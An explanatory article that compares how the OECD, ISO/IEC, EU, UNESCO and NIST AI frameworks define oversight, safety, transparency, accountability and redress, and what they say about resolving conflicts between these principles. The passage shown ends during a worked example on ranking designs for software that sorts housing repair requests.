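# Conflicts between principles in international frameworks for trustworthy AI

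## How the main frameworks define oversight, safety, transparency, accountability and redress

International frameworks for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) set out how organisations should build and use AI systems. Some are recommendations agreed between governments, some are technical standards and some are laws. Most contain similar requirements: people should be able to oversee and stop an AI system, the system should be safe, and the organisation behind it should be open about how it works and answer for what it does. Anyone the system harms should have redress, meaning a way to challenge the result and have the harm put right.

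Doing more to meet one of these principles can mean doing less to meet another. A hospital that publishes every detail of its diagnostic software may help an attacker fool the software. A company that keeps full records of its chatbot's conversations, so that it can answer for them later, also stores a lot of private information. How often such conflicts arise depends partly on how each framework defines its terms. The same term often means different things in different documents, sometimes even in two from the same committee.

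### The bodies and the legal weight of their texts

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich. More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work. Ministers adopted the text in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The OECD revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, and revised several of the principles in May 2024. The recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding, but the OECD expects the countries that adhere to it to do their best to follow it.

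The Recommendation's five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It addresses human oversight and redress within these principles, not as separate ones. Most of the duties fall on "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who only deploy a system that somebody else built.

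The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop technical standards through national member bodies. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a contract or law requires them to. A joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes the standards on AI. Its early survey of the field, ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), is a technical report (TR 24028), which provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) is a full international standard (22989) that defines terms for use in other standards. In the same month, the parent committee, JTC 1, published a vocabulary for information technology in general, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), numbered TS 5723.

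The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a 2022 working page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, helps in comparing the frameworks. Committee members used it to record which of twenty of their published and draft documents defined each of about forty terms. The matrix has no official standing, but it reproduces the wording of the trustworthiness terms in ISO/IEC 22989, and its empty cells show which terms each document leaves undefined.

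An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines are voluntary, but the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legally binding and covers many of the same topics for the riskier uses of AI.

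The Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. The next tier, high-risk systems, carries the strictest duties. It includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, and most carry none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

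The EU's AI Act applies in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review (2026) reports that this amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in hiring, education and credit, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, the part of the Act that bears most on oversight, record-keeping and safety does not yet apply.

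### How a technical standard acquires legal force

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, but the Act does not specify which screens, alarms or test results would be enough. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU, which gives systems that follow the standard a *presumption of conformity*. This means that authorities presume such a system complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that meets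 the requirements another way must make the whole case for compliance itself, so many will prefer the standard. The committee's wording can therefore determine what a legal duty requires in practice.

Companies so far have few harmonised standards to follow. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The other standards were still in development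 that month. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, which carries no presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the ISO/IEC terminology standard word for word in June 2023, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023). The standards bodies of 34 countries had until that December to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Its definitions are therefore the standard vocabulary across Europe, but they give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the standard is not harmonised.

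### Trustworthiness

All these texts aim for "trustworthy" AI, but they define the term differently. The OECD and the EU experts define it by a fixed list of values, so a system that violates privacy is not trustworthy even if all its users are content. ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness without such a list, as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The wording is the same in TR 24028, 22989 and TS 5723, apart from an apostrophe.

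ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are. A rejected job applicant is therefore as much a stakeholder as the employer who bought the software. The definition does not rank stakeholders or separate legitimate expectations from illegitimate ones. If the employer expects speed and the applicant expects a careful reading, a system can meet the first expectation and fail to meet the second, and the definition does not settle whether it is trustworthy. The document's notes add that different characteristics matter in different sectors. Examples include safety, security, privacy, accountability, transparency, reliability and usability.

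The word "verifiable" narrows the idea further, because in ISO/IEC TS 5723 it includes measurability and proof by objective evidence. A response time or an error rate can meet that standard much more easily than respect for human dignity can, which may be why the human dignity row in the SC 42 matrix is empty.

The table sets the definitions of the five principles side by side, using the OECD's wording since 2024.

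| Principle | OECD | ISO/IEC | EU Ethics Guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A safeguard under the human rights principle; also the ability to override, repair or retire a harmful system safely | No definition of human oversight of a system; nearest term is "controllability" (22989) | Part of the first requirement, together with human agency |
| Safety | No unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse or adverse conditions | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable (TR 24028) | Combined with robustness: resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability |
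| Transparency | Meaningful information, appropriate to the context | Appropriate information available to relevant stakeholders (22989) | Traceability, explainability and communication |
| Accountability | Answering for proper functioning and for the other principles | Tracing actions to an entity (TR 24028); being accountable to someone (22989) | Auditability, reporting of negative impacts, handling of trade-offs, redress |
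| Redress | Information for challenging an output, under transparency | No entry in the SC 42 matrix | Under accountability |

### Human oversight

Human oversight usually means that people who understand an AI system monitor it and can intervene, override it or stop it. Under human rights, the OECD asks AI actors for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", partly to guard against misuse and uses the system was not designed for. (The 2019 text used "human determination" instead.) Under safety, since 2024, it also asks for mechanisms that let people override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. These two tasks need rather different overseers. Someone protecting the rights of a benefit applicant must understand the case and have the authority to decide it differently. Someone preventing an accident must be close enough to the off switch to act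 in what may be only seconds.

ISO/IEC has no matching term. The row for oversight in the SC 42 matrix leads to a 2022 standard on corporate governance, which uses the word for a board's monitoring of how an organisation carries out its own policies, whereas the OECD means a person's monitoring of a machine. The closest term is *controllability*, which ISO/IEC 22989 defines as a property that allows "a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". The agent need not be human, so a second program that can shut down the first would satisfy the definition. Because controllability is a property of the system, it also doesn't require anyone to be watching. The 2024 version of the AI Act is much more concrete. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay alert to their own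 tendency to over-rely on it, disregard the output and stop the system.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines autonomy in a way that conflicts with oversight. A system is autonomous if it can change its goal, or the domain in which it is meant to work, "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system that operates under the constraint of such intervention, control or oversight is *heteronomous*, and TS 5723 adds in a note that a controllable system is heteronomous. A system that merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions is *automated*. By these definitions, most vehicles that engineers call autonomous are automated, because a car that plans its own route does not change its own goal. The earlier TR 24028 also described autonomous systems, in a note, as not subject to external control or oversight, but it tied autonomy to self-learning instead of to a change of goal.

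Read strictly, 22989 makes more autonomy mean less oversight by definition. The OECD uses the term more loosely. Its AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", so a system could be both highly autonomous and well supervised. (The OECD also lists the "autonomy of individuals" among the values that AI actors should respect, but there the word has a different meaning.) None of the frameworks lists the autonomy of machines as a principle, so the opposition in 22989 becomes a conflict between principles only where leaving a system alone serves one of them, for instance where a machine reacts faster or errs less often than the person who could overrule it.

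### Safety

No framework requires zero risk. The OECD asks that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks", and ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The phrases sound similar and both require someone to judge what is reasonable or tolerable, but they appear in different contexts.

The OECD spells out the circumstances: normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. A chatbot that behaves well until a user tricks it into giving dangerous instructions is unsafe on this reading if the trick was foreseeable. TR 24028 is more specific about the damage. It took its definition of safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for people who write safety provisions into standards, and took the definition of harm from the same place: injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A wrongful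 refusal of housing benefit is no harm in this sense, however badly it hurts the family concerned. The OECD does bring in risks to human rights, though it does so under accountability, where it asks for risk management in every phase of a system's life. (ISO/IEC documents also contain two definitions of risk itself, and the difference matters for European standards on fundamental rights.)

The ISO/IEC definition of safety is less settled than a quotation from TR 24028 suggests. The SC 42 matrix lists two definitions and marks both as early working definitions, since deprecated. One comes from TR 24028. The other comes from a 2020 report on software testing and defines safety as the expectation that a system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. ISO/IEC 22989 lists safety among the characteristics of trustworthiness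 but does not define it. Its chapter on trustworthiness has subsections on robustness, reliability, controllability and bias, but none on safety. TS 5723 does define safety, using the "under defined conditions" wording, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology then quoted in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

Whether a system counts as safe under TS 5723 depends heavily on who defines the conditions. If a chatbot's developer lists only cooperative users, the chatbot counts as safe under that definition but may still fail the OECD's test.

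### Transparency and explainability

Under the OECD's transparency principle, AI actors should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" for four purposes. The first is to give people a general understanding of AI systems and their limits, and the second is to let them know when they are dealing with one, including at work. The third is to help people affected by a system understand its output, through plain information about the data, factors or logic behind it. The fourth is to enable people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The OECD applies the words "where feasible and useful" only to the third. A company could therefore argue that its model is too complex to explain, but it would still owe anyone adversely affected the information needed to challenge the result. The OECD does not specify what this information would be, if not an explanation.

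ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency separately for organisations and systems. An organisation is transparent if it communicates "appropriate activities and decisions" to relevant stakeholders in a form they can find and understand. A system is transparent if "appropriate information" about it is available to relevant stakeholders, which can include its performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and the rules people followed to label the data. Both definitions come with a warning about inappropriate disclosure, which, in the words of the note on systems, "can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements".

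Under ISO/IEC's newer definition, whether transparency conflicts with security depends on which information counts as "appropriate". A company might withhold the details of a weakness in its model because criminals could exploit them. If those details are not "appropriate" information, the company has lost no transparency and there is no conflict. Under the 2020 report on software testing, which defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data", the same company has become less transparent, though perhaps for excellent reasons. The newer definition is easier to comply with, but it hides what is lost when information is withheld, because ISO/IEC names nobody to decide what "appropriate" covers. The OECD's "appropriate to the context" has the same weakness.

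The frameworks also differ on who should receive the information. The OECD wants to inform the public and the people affected. The AI Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems requires the provider (the maker of the hiring software) to inform the deployer (the employer who uses it), so that the employer can interpret the output and use it properly. An applicant may learn nothing even if the provider fully meets this duty, although other articles of the Act give applicants some rights.

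*Explainability* is narrower. 22989 defines it as the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that an explanation answers the question "Why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. For example, a bank's software may correctly report that it refused a loan because of a short employment history, and the refusal may still be a mistake. The report on software testing again uses a different definition, the "level of understanding" of how the system reached a given result. That level depends on the audience as well as the system, so an engineer and a loan applicant will understand the same printout to different degrees. The EU Ethics Guidelines treat explainability as one part of transparency, while the OECD names the two together and never distinguishes them.

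### Accountability

Accountability has the widest range of meanings. ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines it as the property which ensures that the actions of an entity "may be traced uniquely to that entity". The definition comes from a general information technology vocabulary, and the idea is familiar from computer security, where an administrator wants to know which account deleted a file. It concerns records and does not require anyone to answer for what they contain.

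ISO/IEC 22989 dropped this definition two years later, and the SC 42 matrix marks it as deprecated. Accountability is now defined as the "state of being accountable", which would be circular without the accompanying notes. According to the notes, accountability relates to a responsibility allocated by regulation, agreement or delegation, and involves one person or entity being accountable to another for something, "through particular means and according to particular criteria".

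The OECD defines accountability more broadly than TR 24028, which equates it with traceability. AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other four OECD principles, according to their roles and the context. As a means to this end, they should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that somebody can later analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries.

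Suppose a hospital's scheduling software wrongly moves a patient down the waiting list. The hospital's logs identify the version of the software, the data it used and the employee who approved the new list. These logs fully establish accountability as TR 24028 defines it. They establish little under the definition in 22989, because they do not show to whom the hospital answers, by what procedure or by what standard. The OECD would hold the hospital, and the supplier within its own role, accountable for the mistake and also for whether the software was safe, whether the patient received meaningful information and whether the list treated people fairly.

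How a framework defines accountability affects which conflicts arise. Accountability as tracing requires detailed records, which conflicts with the privacy of the people in them. Accountability as a relationship can sometimes work with fewer records if the parties agree on other means, but it needs someone with the standing to ask questions. Under the OECD's definition, an organisation must answer for all the principles, including how it chose between them when it could not fully meet them all.

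ISO/IEC TS 5723 attempts to combine these meanings of accountability. It keeps the ISO/IEC 22989 wording as its main definition and adds two notes. One note applies to systems and uses the older meaning, unique tracing, citing a 1989 standard. The other applies to governance and defines accountability as the obligation of an individual or organisation to account for its activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results "in a transparent manner". A standard that cites TS 5723 without specifying which note applies could therefore be read as requiring a log, an answerable person, or both.

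The EU texts categorise these requirements differently again. The Ethics Guidelines put traceability under transparency, whereas the OECD has put it under accountability since 2024. The AI Act has no general article on accountability. It requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and it requires providers to include in their quality management an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, which is a form of accountability internal to the company. EN 18286, the only harmonised standard so far, covers quality management, so this internal accountability is likely to be the first form to carry a presumption of conformity.

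### Redress

Redress means that a person can challenge a result and that somebody puts the harm right. The OECD Recommendation only partly covers the first of these. Under its transparency principle, AI actors should provide information that enables those "adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output". The Recommendation does not say who must hear the challenge, set a time limit for an answer, or mention compensation or correction. It uses the word "repaired", but about the AI system. The OECD's later guidance for businesses goes further on redress, which it calls remediation.

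Placing redress under transparency makes it a question of information, so an organisation can meet the principle by sending a clear explanation and then refuse to reconsider its decision. The EU Ethics Guidelines instead list redress under accountability, next to auditability, which ties it to the duty to answer for harm. Under the AI Act of 2024, individuals can complain to a supervisory authority and, for certain high-risk decisions, ask the deployer for an explanation. Neither right obliges anyone to remedy the damage, so they must seek a remedy under other law.

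The SC 42 matrix of ISO/IEC vocabulary contains about forty terms, but has no entry for redress, remedy, complaint or appeal. The committee's standards may still cover the subject, since a document can require a complaints procedure without defining one. But people who want to include redress in a standard have no agreed definition to copy, as they do for robustness, reliability or controllability. Redress also fits awkwardly into a vocabulary of characteristics, because an institution provides it after a system goes on sale, and only if somebody complains, whereas an engineer can test reliability beforehand.

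### Changes to the ISO/IEC vocabulary since 2022

The trustworthiness definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 have not changed so far. ISO/IEC (2025) put a first amendment to the vote between August and November 2025. The draft adds terms for generative AI, such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", but does not change the list of trustworthiness terms. The closest it comes to trustworthiness is a short passage on AI alignment, which it describes as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI in line with human values and expectations. The amendment is not yet in force. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) gives the amendment's publication date as 17 March 2027.

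SC 42 also registered a second amendment in October 2025. The listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025) does not state a subject, so the amendment could revise the trustworthiness terms. ISO (2022) has closed a regular review of TS 5723 and still lists the first edition. Separate SC 42 documents on controllability, explainability and transparency were in draft when the committee's members drew up their matrix, and the definition in the controllability draft was copied from 22989.

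## What the frameworks say to do when principles conflict

The OECD Recommendation contains no rule for conflicts between its principles. The OECD says that the principles "are complementary and should be considered as a whole", so a company can't publish everything it has for the sake of transparency and ignore safety. But "complementary" also suggests that the principles support each other, which isn't always true. The EU's expert group, UNESCO and the US standards agency NIST all openly acknowledge conflicts, and their advice differs somewhat.

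### How the OECD principles leave room for conflicts

The OECD deals with conflicts indirectly, through qualifying phrases. Safeguards, information and record-keeping need only be "appropriate to the context". Under four passages, AI actors should also act consistently with the state of the art. They should explain individual results "where feasible and useful", provide override mechanisms "as appropriate", and manage risk according to their role, the context and "their ability to act". Each phrase lets an organisation do less on one principle for a good reason, which can be another principle.

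Suppose a bank's fraud-detection software blocks a customer's account. The customer wants to know what triggered the block so that she can contest it, but the bank fears that disclosing the trigger would help criminals avoid it. She can cite the Recommendation's passage entitling adversely affected people to the information they need to challenge an output. The bank can answer that the information must be appropriate to the context, and that a detailed explanation is not appropriate in fraud prevention. Both readings are fair, and nothing in the Recommendation settles the dispute.

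The OECD states a few duties without a qualifier such as "where feasible". AI actors should respect human rights, including non-discrimination and privacy, throughout a system's life. The OECD never says that these rights outrank duties such as providing explanations, though one could infer it. Such a ranking wouldn't help when two of the unqualified values conflict.

The drafting process may partly explain this. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to scope the principles. The group had more than fifty experts and met only four times, between September 2018 and February 2019, which gave them little opportunity to agree on which principles should take priority over others. The committee then wrote a draft Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting in mid-March, about ten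 weeks before ministers adopted it. The OECD presents the general wording as deliberate, saying it wanted a standard "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time".

### The 2024 revision of the OECD principles

In May 2024, after a five-year review, the OECD made several changes that relate to conflicts between principles, but none adds a rule for resolving them.

Under the new passage on override and decommissioning, people should be able to override or decommission a system "safely", presumably because switching it off can cause harm. If software controls a city's water pressure, an abrupt shutdown could burst pipes or leave a hospital without water. The operator may have to choose between keeping a faulty system running and risking a dangerous shutdown, and the words "as appropriate" leave that choice to them.

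The OECD also moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle. The risks listed there include harmful bias, threats to safety, security and privacy, and violations of labour and intellectual property rights. An organisation that assesses all of these together is more likely to notice conflicts, such as a new security measure that makes its system harder for outsiders to inspect. The Recommendation includes no method for comparing the two effects.

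The revision comes closest to naming a conflict where it deals with false information. Under the human rights principle, AI actors should now address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, "while respecting freedom of expression". Under the safety principle, mechanisms should strengthen the integrity of information "while ensuring respect for freedom of expression". The safety principle calls for these mechanisms only "where technically feasible", but it attaches no similar condition to free expression. On a close reading, free expression therefore limits what a platform may do against falsehoods. A platform could label an AI-generated video, show it to fewer people or delete it, but the OECD does not indicate which of these still respects free expression. The next review is due by 2029.

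### The EU Ethics Guidelines

The European Commission set up its independent expert group in June 2018, and the group published its guidelines about nine months later (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A public consultation on the December 2018 draft drew more than 500 comments (European Commission, 2019, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*).

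The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI derive their seven requirements from four ethical principles, which are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They discuss conflicts twice. For tensions between the four principles, they say "there is no fixed solution". Their example is predictive policing, which may reduce crime, but through surveillance that intrudes on liberty and privacy. According to the guidelines, practitioners cannot be expected to find the right answer in the principles alone and should rely on "reasoned, evidence-based reflection" rather than intuition.

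The other passage, under the accountability requirement, sets out a procedure. An organisation should identify the interests and values that its system affects, acknowledge any conflict between them, and evaluate the possible trade-offs by their risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. The decision should be "reasoned and properly documented". Whoever makes it must answer for it and keep reviewing whether it is still right. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the work "should not proceed in that form". The experts also regarded some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so no benefit can justify violating them.

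*Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, an entry in an online collection of ethics guides, reproduces the questions that the experts wrote for organisations testing the guidelines. One was whether the organisation had set up a mechanism to identify relevant interests and potential trade-offs. Another was "How do you decide on such trade-offs?", followed by a question about whether it had documented the decision. These questions constrain the process of deciding much more than the outcome. A company could answer all of them after a brief discussion of a trade-off, as long as it kept a record. The final assessment list, which the group presented in July 2020, is a self-assessment, so the company would also assess its own answers.

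Part of this procedure has since become law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate balance" when they implement its requirements together, but does not define that balance. Providers must also include in their technical documentation any decisions about possible trade-offs in the technical solutions they chose. Once these duties apply, authorities will be able to request the documentation, but people affected by the system generally will not.

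### UNESCO's proportionality test

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Like the OECD's, it is not legally binding. UNESCO acknowledges that in practice "there may be tensions between these values and principles", and prescribes a case-by-case assessment guided by proportionality. The idea comes from law and means, roughly, that a measure must not do more damage than its purpose justifies. Anyone who limits a human right needs a lawful basis, and the limitation must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. UNESCO expects such decisions to involve a broad range of stakeholders, ethical deliberation and an impact assessment. (Courts apply a related test to rights under the EU Charter.)

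UNESCO turns this into a test for anyone who wants to use AI. They have to justify both the choice to use it at all and the choice of method:

- The method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
- It should not infringe the Recommendation's foundational values, and in particular must not violate or abuse human rights.
- It should suit the context and have rigorous scientific foundations.

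In addition, nothing done in the course of a system's life may exceed what is necessary for the aim.

Suppose a public library wants to know how busy it is at different hours. Cameras with face recognition and an infrared beam at the door would count visitors equally well, but the cameras would also identify them. That is more than the library needs, so it should install the beam. This case is easy because the library gives up nothing. If it also wanted to know how many different people visit in a month, the beam would not be enough. The library would then have to judge whether that figure justifies identifying its readers, and the test of necessity does not settle that question.

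UNESCO also sets some limits that do not depend on weighing principles against each other. If a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". UNESCO also says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It bans violations of human rights but permits proportionate limitations on the same rights, so deciding whether a camera system violates privacy or only limits it requires another judgement about proportionality.

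### Trade-offs in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy protection and the control of harmful bias. It states that addressing them one at a time is not enough, because "tradeoffs are usually involved".

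The chapter's examples include conflicts between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and between interpretability and privacy. In another example, an organisation with little data uses a privacy-enhancing technique that makes the system less accurate, which affects fairness. A clinic might make the records of its few patients with a rare disease less precise so that nobody can recognise them. The software would then learn less about that disease, and those patients would get worse predictions than everyone else.

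According to NIST, technical analysis can show that a trade-off between principles exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That decision depends on the values at stake in the setting, and NIST says organisations should make it in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable".

The chapter does give a partial ranking. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for all the other characteristics, since privacy and good explanations add little to a system that doesn't work. It also gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. And it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with its repeated calls for balancing. If the weakest characteristic sets the level, then excellent security can't make up for gross unfairness, and averaging scores across the seven characteristics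 is a mistake.

NIST's *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023), published the same month as the framework, describes systematically balancing the characteristics of trustworthy AI as a key challenge and says that NIST intends to develop guidance on it with the wider community.

NIST is now revising the framework, but for other reasons. According to the introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on NIST's website, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This could change which trade-offs the framework mentions. The current chapter describes fairness in terms of equality and equity, and it encourages organisations to seek diverse views. If NIST cuts these passages, users will read less about conflicts between fairness and accuracy but will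 still face them just as often. The framework's name may also change. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

### Which conflicts are unavoidable

In 2019, the year the OECD and EU texts appeared, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that lists of principles were useful but risked postponing the real debate. They compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which has used four principles for decades: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. Even the strongest defenders of those principles accept that doctors also need guidance on how to apply them to a case and balance them when they conflict.

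A committee of the UK House of Lords considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Yet some programs could already diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but could not fully explain their diagnoses. Patients might reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis, and the committee's wording does not allow for that.

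Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that researchers and regulators focus on the tensions themselves. They picked out four as especially important:

- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
- more accurate predictions, against fair and equal treatment
- personalised services, against solidarity and citizenship
- convenience through automation, against self-fulfilment and dignity

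Regulators could study what resolved a tension between principles in several cases and base standards on the results. One case was the collaboration between Google DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in London, where earlier diagnosis of acute kidney injury conflicted with the privacy of patients' records.

Whittlestone and colleagues also separated strict trade-offs from contingent tensions. In a strict trade-off, nobody can get more of one value without giving up some of another. Somebody has to choose, and they regard this as a political process that needs extensive public engagement. A contingent tension results from present technology or social arrangements, so research or better rules might remove it. An organisation can wait for that, but waiting delays the benefits for people who could have had them now. If it wants to use today's technology, it still has to choose.

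Many tensions between principles depend on circumstances or on what a term means. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) searched the technical literature for interactions between accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, they describe ten, of which only about half are mainly conflicts.

| Properties | Usual direction | What Sanderson and colleagues found in the literature |
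|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Depends | Resistance to attacks may raise accuracy with little training data and tends to lower it with a lot |
| Accuracy and fairness | Conflict | Fairness measures never raise overall accuracy and typically lower it |
| Accuracy and privacy | Mostly conflict | Adding noise to protect privacy usually costs little accuracy, but costs more for under-represented groups |
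| Accuracy and explainability | Often conflict | Simpler models are easier to explain but may be less accurate; a separate explanatory model avoids the loss but may misdescribe the original |
| Fairness and robustness | Depends | Resistance to attacks can widen gaps between groups; resistance to word substitutions can narrow them |
| Fairness and privacy | Conflict | Added noise tends to reduce fairness; specially built models can soften the effect |
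| Fairness and transparency | Mostly support | Openness exposes unfairness, but can help people game the system |
| Privacy and robustness | Support | One method can serve both |
| Transparency and explainability | Support | Developers can reuse the documentation they need for explanations |
| Transparency with privacy and robustness | Conflict, but disputed | Published details can help attackers and expose individuals; critics doubt that secrecy protects systems well |

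In the accuracy and robustness row, the answer depends on how robustness is defined. If it means coping with wrongly labelled training data, it probably goes together with accuracy. If it means resisting attacks, whether the two conflict depends on how much data the developer has. The accuracy and privacy row also involves fairness, because a small average loss of accuracy can fall mostly on a minority.

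Sanderson and colleagues chose the six properties because researchers had already studied how they interact. They left out accountability, partly because it is hard to quantify, and human oversight and redress are not among the six either. The catalogue is therefore most useful for conflicts that engineers can measure.

### Four ways to decide

When a conflict is unavoidable, at least for now, there are four general methods for deciding what to do. The frameworks mix them.

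**Balancing** compares how much each option gains on one principle with how much it loses on another, so a tiny gain in accuracy won't justify a huge loss of privacy. NIST recommends it by name, and UNESCO's proportionality test is a stricter form, because the aim must first be legitimate and the measure necessary. Balancing requires some way to compare unlike things. Whittlestone and colleagues accept that weighing costs and benefits can help but object to relying on it alone, because values are vague and numbers often hide value judgements.

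**Ranking** puts one principle above another in advance. It is quick and predictable, but in its simplest form the smallest gain on the higher principle outweighs any loss on the lower one. Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may "haphazardly resolve tensions by simply selecting one principle" to dominate, without properly gauging the risks and benefits. In Canca's (2020) more careful version, autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm, and justice are core principles, which matter for their own sake. Transparency, privacy and consent are instrumental and matter to the extent that they protect the core principles. On this view, an organisation that has to choose between publishing more and protecting patients can publish less if the extra information wouldn't help anybody make a decision or obtain fair treatment. The method is less helpful when two core principles conflict, and not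 everyone accepts that privacy is only instrumental. UNESCO, for example, treats privacy as a right, although it also describes it as essential to protecting dignity and autonomy.

**Fixed limits** exclude some options whatever their benefits. UNESCO excludes social scoring, for example, and the EU experts exclude violations of human dignity. The advantage is that no promised benefit, however large, can justify an exception. But fixed limits give no guidance on choosing among the remaining options, which is where most everyday conflicts arise.

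**Delegation** leaves the decision to the organisation that builds or uses the system. The OECD does this through its qualifiers and NIST does it openly. The organisation usually knows the setting better than an international committee could, but it may also profit from the system while other people bear the harm. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) proposes that organisations look for tensions early, prioritise and weight the principles, then justify and document the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* argues that some bias is unavoidable in statistical predictions, and calls for deliberate, reasoned and "publicly legitimated" choices about which biases to accept. A company that only documents its decision internally does not meet the last condition, because the public has no say in it.

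### A worked example

A city wants safe, explainable software to sort repair requests from tenants in public housing, so that gas leaks and faulty wiring come before dripping taps. It measures safety by how many of 100 dangerous faults the software puts at the top of the list, and explainability by how many of 100 tenants, after reading the explanation, can correctly say why their request was placed where it was. The three designs and all the numbers are invented.

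| Design | Dangerous faults at the top, per 100 | Tenants who understand, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A: a points system with published rules | 84 | 90 |
| B: a large model that reads letters and photos | 94 | 50 |
| C: an older commercial product | 80 | 70 |

The city can discard C at once. Design A finds more dangerous faults than C and more tenants understand it, so nobody who cares about either principle has a reason to prefer C. This conclusion requires no view on how important safety is compared with explainability. (Price could still be a reason to choose C, but then the city should admit that it is trading both principles for money.)

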